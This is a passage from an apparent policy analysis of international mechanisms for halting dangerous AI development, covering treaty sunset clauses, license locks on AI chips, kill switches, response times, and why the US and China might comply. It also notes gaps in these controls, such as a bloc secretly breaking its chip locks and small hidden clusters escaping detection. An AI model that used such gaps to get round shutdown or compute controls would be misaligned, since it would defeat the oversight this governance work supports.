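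As under Canada's Emergencies Act, confirmation comes after the order. The draft also prevents the kind of favoritism that critics suspected in June 2026, because a general limit applies to every developer. But the sunset clause limits only the Director-General. Once the Council approves a change, the draft sets no further expiry date, and with a bare quorum of ten members, six could make it permanent. A renewal vote in the full conference would give the other states more control.

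The power is also narrower than it appears, because a lower limit on training would not by itself stop a model that a developer had already trained.

### Locks on the chips

Under all the proposals so far, governments or companies would have to carry out the order. Locks on the chips would give an authority its own means of execution. In a simple version, they would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer fits each AI chip with a secure processor that checks for a valid license.
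2. The license runs out after a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation.
3. Each participating bloc of countries must sign the renewal with its own cryptographic key.
4. If a bloc refuses, the chip stops, or falls back to a short list of permitted uses.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar license, issued by a national regulator or a treaty body, as a "pause button". How quickly it stops chips depends on the length of the license. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average chip keeps running for half the license term after the issuer stops renewing licenses, which is 12 hours for a one-day license and 15 days for a thirty-day license. Shorter licenses make a halt faster, but with a one-day license, a network failure or a diplomatic quarrel could shut down useful systems within a day.

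Aarne and Petrie expect that countries would rarely withhold their keys. The threat of doing so would mainly give countries that are behind in AI some leverage to persuade the leading countries to slow down or share their technology. But a bloc might use the threat in an unrelated dispute. The chips could reduce the damage by always allowing some uses, such as running models that the members had already confirmed to be safe.

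Another safeguard would be to let a majority of blocs renew the licenses. A single bloc could then no longer coerce the others by threatening to withhold renewal, but it also couldn't halt a dangerous system on its own. With only three blocs, two could still combine against the third. A bloc could also cheat by secretly breaking the locks on its own chips and then refusing to renew everyone else's licenses, which would give it a huge advantage.

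Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller countries could act as one approver for updates to the rules built into the chips. If the bloc could also withhold licenses, these countries would have a stronger decision right than any other proposal offers, because they could stop a system as well as vote on the rules. They would still need a quick way to decide among themselves, so the speed objection would apply within the bloc too.

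None of this could happen soon, because new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a cruder method that would work with existing chips. If countries moved their AI chips into monitored data centers, each center's operator could cut power to all of its chips from a single point.

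The difficulty would be finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which estimated that there were about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

### How fast each proposal would be

The next table compares the proposals on the three timescales of an AI crisis, assuming that someone has raised the alarm and the host government cooperates.

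| Proposal | Hours | Days to weeks | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant treaty and national powers | Only through switches that developers have already built in | Yes, if the national powers are already law | Yes, if states are willing to sign |
| Joint suspension | No | Only with a named decision-maker and binding duties | Yes |
| Conditional treaty | No, unless the institutes have already finished their tests | Yes | Yes |
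| Draft treaty agency | The decision could be fast enough, but it would not stop a trained model | Partly, through tighter limits | Yes |
| Withheld keys | Only with licenses of about a day or less | Yes, on chips with locks | Yes |

In a crisis that lasts hours, only the developer, its cloud provider or the host government could realistically act. Chatham House asks developers to build in two controls. A circuit breaker would trip automatically when a model's output met a preset condition, such as solving the main problem that had kept someone from carrying out a biological attack. A kill switch would pause or shut down the whole system. States could still vote beforehand on the conditions that must trip the breaker, so no international official would need to act when it tripped.

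The proposals are most useful when a crisis lasts for days or weeks. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its developer's servers. A safety institute takes three days to confirm the finding, and the host government then gets the model switched off in nine hours, as the US government did in June 2026. If the harm doubled every three days, it would reach about 2.2 times its starting size by the shutdown. During a ten-day debate among states, it would grow tenfold.

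Stolen weights are harder to deal with, because the authorities must first find the computers that the thieves are using. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks. Finding one with 10,000 advanced chips would probably be fairly easy. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. An emergency authority could act against thieves who rented space in a known data center, but might never find a small group with its own hardware. If a developer had published the weights, no one could recall them under any of the five proposals.

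Most of the important decisions that can be made over months need no emergency power. States can agree on a training limit before any developer reaches it, and a long debate does little harm while everyone observes the limit. Finke suggests a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

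But a fixed limit becomes looser over time, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months, which an annual conference could not do. The Director-General's power to tighten a limit for thirty days would help here, even if the broader agreement developed at an ordinary diplomatic pace.

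### Why would the United States or China obey?

Wilkinson and colleagues explain why the United States and China resist enforceable agreements. The United States sees no reason to restrict its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Both hope more advanced AI will give them an advantage their rivals cannot match.

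One reply is to let each host government carry out the order itself. Scholefield and colleagues make the member states responsible for pausing development, so American officials would deal with American companies under American law. Domestic enforcement would be easier to accept than foreign enforcement, and in June 2026 it proved fast. But it gives a government no reason to obey. A treaty could make refusal more awkward by requiring each host to pass a law in advance obliging its regulator to carry out a valid order unless the head of government publicly refuses within 24 hours. The government would keep the final say but would have to defend any refusal.

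Having the host carry out the shutdown would also partly address China's objection. A complete halt may be easier to verify than a promise of caution, because outsiders can check that a data center is switched off without seeing any weights, but they need detailed access to check that a company is training a model safely.

Another reply is that each side would accept halts if they also bound its rival. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show when such an agreement would hold. In a simpler version, suppose that keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning the AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth 0. Suppose also that whoever breaks the agreement first has a 75 percent chance of winning, as long as the race does not end in catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for keeping it, so both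 sides would be tempted to break it.

Suppose the race has a probability *c* of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing to either side. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.125 × (1 − *c*), which is less than 1 if *c* is above 1/9 (about 11 percent). Aarne and Petrie reach a similar figure of about 10 percent. But if winning were worth 3 instead of 1.5, *c* would have to exceed about 56 percent. Governments that expect lasting dominance from superintelligence might well value winning that highly, so the argument will persuade them only if they also think the race is very dangerous.

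Reciprocity also works less well for single orders than for a general limit. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones. If an authority halted development at the leading American company for thirty days while Chinese companies kept working, the United States could lose about a seventh of its lead. Even a rule that applied equally to every model with the same dangerous ability would mostly halt development in the leading country, because that country would usually reach the ability first. A limit on new training that took effect in both countries on the same day would be easier for Washington to accept.

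Compensation could help with the commercial losses from a halt. Scholefield and colleagues discuss rewards for joining a treaty, such as trade and a share of AI's benefits, rather than payment for a halt. Such payment could be expensive. A hypothetical developer with $60 billion in yearly sales would lose about $5 billion if all its models were offline for thirty days, which is more than the UN's regular budget for 2025. The treaty's members could afford that together, but the money would not restore a developer's lost lead.

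They could also penalise a country that refused. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes restricting non-members' access to the most advanced chips. American companies design many of these chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all advanced processors. The Netherlands and Taiwan could therefore penalise even the United States, if they were willing to risk American retaliation. The penalty would take months to work, however, because it would cut off new chips without stopping those already running.

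A host could also leave the treaty. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. A thirty-day halt would end before a host that gave notice could lawfully leave. But powerful states do not always wait, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, before the treaty expired.

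Finke expects that, without locks on the chips, governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That is a weak reason to give up a lead in AI, but it may be enough for a short halt that the host government already partly wants. WHO declarations have helped officials justify restrictions they already favored, and a finding by an international panel could do the same for a president reluctant to act alone against a powerful company.
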